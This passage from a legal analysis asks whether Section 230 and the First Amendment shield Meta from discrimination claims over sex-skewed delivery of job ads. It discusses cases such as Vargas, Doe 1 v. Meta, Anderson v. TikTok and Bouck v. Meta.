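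In June 2026, Meta argued in the scam-ads case that the Consumer Federation of America brought in the District of Columbia that deciding how to monitor, moderate or disseminate other people's content is at the core of publishing. In a discrimination case, it could compare Facebook's decisions about which ads go in which feeds to a newspaper editor's decisions about which stories go on the front page. Meta also says its ad tools are neutral because any misuse comes from the advertisers.

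Meta also relies on *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a platform keeps its immunity even after learning that someone else's content is unlawful. If that rule covered ad delivery, Meta would keep its immunity even after reading the audits and changing nothing.

Ninth Circuit precedent supports much of this argument. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a website used machine learning to recommend discussion groups, and a user died after buying drugs from someone he had met on the site. The court held that recommending groups was publishing. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), members of Myanmar's Rohingya minority alleged that Facebook's algorithm had spread posts inciting violence against them because such posts drew more engagement. The court ruled for Meta in terms that describe ad delivery almost exactly, writing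 that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user has not asked for the content.

### The plaintiff's argument: the claim attacks the sorting

A plaintiff would answer that the harm in both of those cases came from what other people had posted, whereas a woman who missed the Domino's ad has no complaint about what it says and wishes she had seen it.

Under the *Barnes* test, courts also consider what the plaintiff wants the law to require of the platform. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a teenager sued a dating app that had matched him with adults who abused him. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claim, partly because Grindr would have had to monitor users' content to prevent such matches. A duty not to sort people by sex does not require Facebook to edit or remove any ad. The Variance Reduction System, for example, changes the advertiser's bids without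 changing the ad.

Meta could reply that the content still matters, because nobody would sue over missing an ad for shoes. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia addressed a version of this argument when it let the Equal Rights Center's case over college ads proceed. It reasoned that a platform does not become immune merely because the harm could not have happened without someone else's content. Brody describes the case as one of the few that concern only ad delivery, so few courts have faced the question this directly.

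The highest court in Massachusetts has given plaintiffs a fuller version of the argument. Mass Law Blog's *Commonwealth v. Meta* (2026) explains the April ruling in the state's lawsuit, which accused Meta of designing Instagram to make children use it compulsively. The court held unanimously that Section 230 bars a claim only if the claim would make the platform liable both for disseminating information and for its content. Features such as infinite scroll affect how Instagram publishes posts, but the state did not blame the posts themselves. The court said the same reasoning could apply to algorithms.

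The Domino's job ad is a harder case than infinite scroll, because the ad's content makes missing it a loss. But the woman's claim does not depend on anything being wrong with that content, so the Massachusetts test should still favor her. Federal courts in California do not have to follow that test.

In those courts, she could try to distinguish *Doe 1*. The Ninth Circuit noted that the plaintiffs there had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts, or that Meta had singled out violence-prone users. A discrimination plaintiff alleges that the system treats users differently. If Meta's records showed that the delivery model used sex as an input, Meta could hardly call the model neutral. If the model had only learned a pattern from clicks, Meta could compare it to the system in *Dyroff*, which also drew on users' attributes. The audits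 cannot show whether the model used sex or only learned from clicks, and that uncertainty affects immunity as well as intent.

### *Vargas* and the difference between targeting and delivery

The most helpful federal appeals ruling on discriminatory ads is the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent, and four other users alleged that Facebook's tools let housing advertisers hide ads from people like them. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because of Section 230. The appeals court reversed, holding that the users were suing Facebook as a "co-developer" of content and not merely as a publisher. One judge dissented, but only on standing.

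The majority relied on how the tools worked. Facebook chose categories such as sex and number of children, decided which users belonged in each, and gave advertisers menus and buttons for excluding them. Facebook tried to distinguish *Roommates.com* in three ways:

- Roommates.com had made users state their characteristics, while Facebook did so only for some, such as age and gender. The court answered that Facebook's algorithms inferred others, even when users had not meant to reveal them.
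- Facebook did not require advertisers to exclude anyone. The court pointed out that Roommates.com had not forced its users to discriminate either.
- Facebook offered the same tools to advertisers of every kind. The court replied that it had promoted them to housing companies in particular, using success stories from the industry.

Facebook asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had provided "neutral tools" that advertisers "allegedly chose to misuse", according to MediaPost's *Courts Side Against Meta In Battles Over Discriminatory Ads*. The court refused in October 2023.

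*Vargas* does not settle whether Section 230 covers delivery. The users alleged that Facebook had built tools for excluding people and that advertisers had used them. When Domino's asks for all adults, it excludes nobody, and the delivery system gives it no setting for gender. The majority mentioned an ad-delivery algorithm only when it discussed standing. The decision is also unpublished, so unlike *Doe 1*, it does not bind later judges. In *Liapes*, the California Court of Appeal extended similar reasoning to delivery, but it assumed that the algorithm used age and gender, as the plaintiff had alleged.

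However, Facebook's argument about misuse is weaker for delivery than it was in *Vargas*, because a neutral advertiser has not misused anything. Goldman points out in *Uh-Oh, the Ninth Circuit Is Messing Again With Its Roommates Ruling* that if the advertisers did nothing wrong, either Facebook added the illegality or nobody is responsible. A plaintiff would argue that Facebook is responsible, but she would still need a statute that covers Facebook's conduct.

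### Whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has rejected immunity for at least some recommendations. *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after copying a video of people choking themselves that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The court let her mother sue over the recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression, not information that someone else had provided.

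The Third Circuit based this conclusion on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms engage in protected speech when they select and arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit held that if a curated feed is the platform's speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's speech under Section 230.

It is unclear whether *Anderson* covers ads. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court left open the status of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", and TikTok had conceded that its algorithm did not. Meta could argue that its system only predicts clicks from past behavior. A plaintiff would point out that the auction also includes advertisers' bids and a quality score based on Meta's own standards. The Third Circuit also stressed that Nylah had not searched for the video. Ads in a feed also appear without a search, unlike job search results.

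In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman rejects the reasoning in *Anderson*. He argues that publishers have always chosen what to promote, and that promoting someone's work does not make it the publisher's own. He adds that if recommendation did not count as publishing, the immunity would cover little more than file storage. This is a strong objection to *Anderson*, but a discrimination plaintiff does not need to refute it. She can accept that delivering an ad is publishing and argue, as the Massachusetts court held, that she is not seeking to hold the platform liable for the ad's content.

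The Ninth Circuit may yet narrow its reading of Section 230. All three judges in *Doe 1* wrote or joined separate opinions saying that their court had read the statute too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, compared a platform that makes recommendations to "a direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". The comparison to a recruiter could help a plaintiff argue that Facebook is an employment agency. Judge Ryan Nelson thought that individualized algorithms were especially far from traditional publishing, and ad delivery is individualized. The plaintiffs asked a larger panel to rehear the case, but the court does not appear to have announced a decision.

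Another ruling has made the immunity less useful to platforms early in a case. In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply Section 230. Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. She warns that smaller services will have to pay for long lawsuits that Section 230 should ultimately defeat, and may remove users' speech to avoid them. The ruling could let a plaintiff challenging ad delivery get access to Meta's records without first waiting for an appeal.

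### Why generative ad tools change little for a lawful ad

Meta now also helps write ads, which could make it a provider of their content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the case about fraudulent investment ads, the plaintiffs pointed to three tools. As Tushnet describes them, one picks an ad's format and layout, another recombines the advertiser's images and text, and a third, Advantage+ Creative, generates new images and text. When a Reuters reporter asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about earning 10% a week, it added a promise of steady income from a "proven system". In March 2026, Judge Seeborg held that Section 230 did not defeat the case at that stage, because Meta had allegedly generated some of the false statements.

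On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which investment advisers complained that scammers had used their names and photographs in ads. The advisers argued that Meta had helped develop the fraud by amplifying the ads with its algorithms. According to Goldman, Seeborg held that amplification was only "facilitation" and that Meta's tools were neutral. The law professor Seth Oranburg likewise writes in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that Section 230 protects targeting an audience but not generating an ad's content.

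That distinction works against a plaintiff who challenges skewed delivery, because choosing an audience falls on the protected side. *Bouck* does little to help her. The investment ads were illegal because of their false statements, so Meta could contribute to the illegality by writing some of those statements. If Meta's software rewrote the Domino's ad to say "Flexible hours, great tips", Meta would have helped write a lawful sentence, but the alleged illegality would still be in who saw the ad.

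*Bouck* would matter more if the generated content caused the skew. Ali and colleagues found that an ad's picture accounted for almost all of the difference between two ads' audiences. Suppose an employer uploads a photograph of a truck, Meta's tool adds a male driver, and the delivery system then shows the ad mostly to men. A plaintiff could argue that Meta created the part of the ad that caused the skew. Her argument would be even stronger if the tool wrote text that expressed a preference for men. The 2021 and 2024 audits did not test these tools.

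*Suddeth* is also easier to distinguish than its language suggests. The scammers had broken the law before Meta distributed their ads, and Seeborg stressed that they had chosen to use neutral tools for illegal purposes, whereas an employer that asks Facebook to show a truthful job ad to everyone has no illegal purpose.

### Three divisions of responsibility

How much responsibility a platform can shift to the advertiser depends on what the advertiser asked for. Section 230 does not protect an employer from liability for its own ad, because the employer provided the content. If the platform is immune, the employer may be the only defendant left.

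An employer that tells Facebook to show a job ad only to men has discriminated openly. Facebook's responsibility depends on how it helped. Under the reasoning in *Vargas*, Facebook loses its Section 230 immunity if it created the category "men" and gave the employer a button for selecting it. It would have a better defense if the employer uploaded its own list of men's names, because Facebook would have supplied only a general tool for uploading lists. Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop employers from targeting job ads by sex, so most new disputes are likely to involve advertisers that did not request a skewed audience.

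When an advertiser requests conversions, the platform's predictions produce skew. An employer's request for applicants is lawful and does not mention sex. Facebook can argue that it did what its customer wanted, but that defense is stronger on the merits than under Section 230. A business need for applicants might justify the skew, but it does not show that Domino's supplied the predictions. The Equal Rights Center's case resembles this situation because the college audit did not test the reach objective.

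An auditor could estimate how much of the skew depends on the objective by running a pair of ads under both objectives at the same time. Suppose the gap between the Domino's and Instacart audiences is 12 percentage points under the conversion objective and five under the reach objective. The advertiser's choice to optimize for conversions cannot explain the five points. The other seven depend on both that choice and how the platform carries it out, so a court could not assign them to either party from the numbers alone. Imana and colleagues ran their two rounds at different times, so their results do not support such an exact division.

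The case against the platform is strongest when the advertiser requests reach and delivery is still skewed. The employer has asked Facebook to show a lawful ad to as many people as possible, so Facebook cannot say that the employer wanted likely applicants or misused a neutral tool. The 2021 audit found significant skew in the delivery of such ads for all three pairs of jobs. In the Ninth Circuit, Facebook could still argue that matching people with ads is publishing. The better answer is that Section 230 should not apply, because no other party's unlawful content or conduct is at issue. No appeals court appears to have decided this question.

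The argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 can later defeat her claim, which Goldman calls a "switcheroo." In *Bouck*, the allegation that Meta had helped write the false statements got the claims past Section 230, but it also meant that federal securities law barred them. A plaintiff who proves that Facebook alone skewed a job ad may similarly weaken her argument that Facebook was acting as the employer's agent or aiding the employer's discrimination. She would do better with a law that covers the platform directly, such as the D.C. Human Rights Act or, if a court applied them, Title VII's rules for employment agencies.

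### The First Amendment

A platform may also claim a constitutional right to choose who sees an ad. The main obstacle to that claim is *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). The city had ordered a newspaper to stop printing help-wanted ads in columns arranged by sex, and the newspaper argued that the layout was an editorial judgment. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4, reasoning that the ads were commercial speech and that hiring by sex was illegal, so the newspaper had no more right to promote it than to run ads for narcotics.

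Meta could distinguish that case because the column headings told readers which sex the employer wanted, while a neutral ad proposes only a lawful job. It could also cite *Moody* to argue that distributing other people's speech is itself expressive. But *Moody* concerned state laws that limited how platforms could apply their own content standards to posts. It is hard to identify any message that Facebook expresses by showing a driving job to Mark instead of Anna, especially if the system selects viewers only by how likely it predicts they are to click.

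Even if delivery counts as commercial speech, the government can regulate it if the rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than necessary. Preventing job discrimination is such an interest. A ban on using sex to choose an ad's audience would be easier to defend than an order requiring every ad to reach a fixed mix of men and women.

The constitutional argument could also weaken Meta's claim to immunity. If a platform calls ad delivery its own expression, a court in the Third Circuit could hold, as the appeals court did against TikTok in *Anderson*, that Section 230 does not protect a company's own speech. Meta can avoid that problem in the Ninth Circuit for now, because the court in *Doe 1* refused to treat a recommendation algorithm as the platform's own message.
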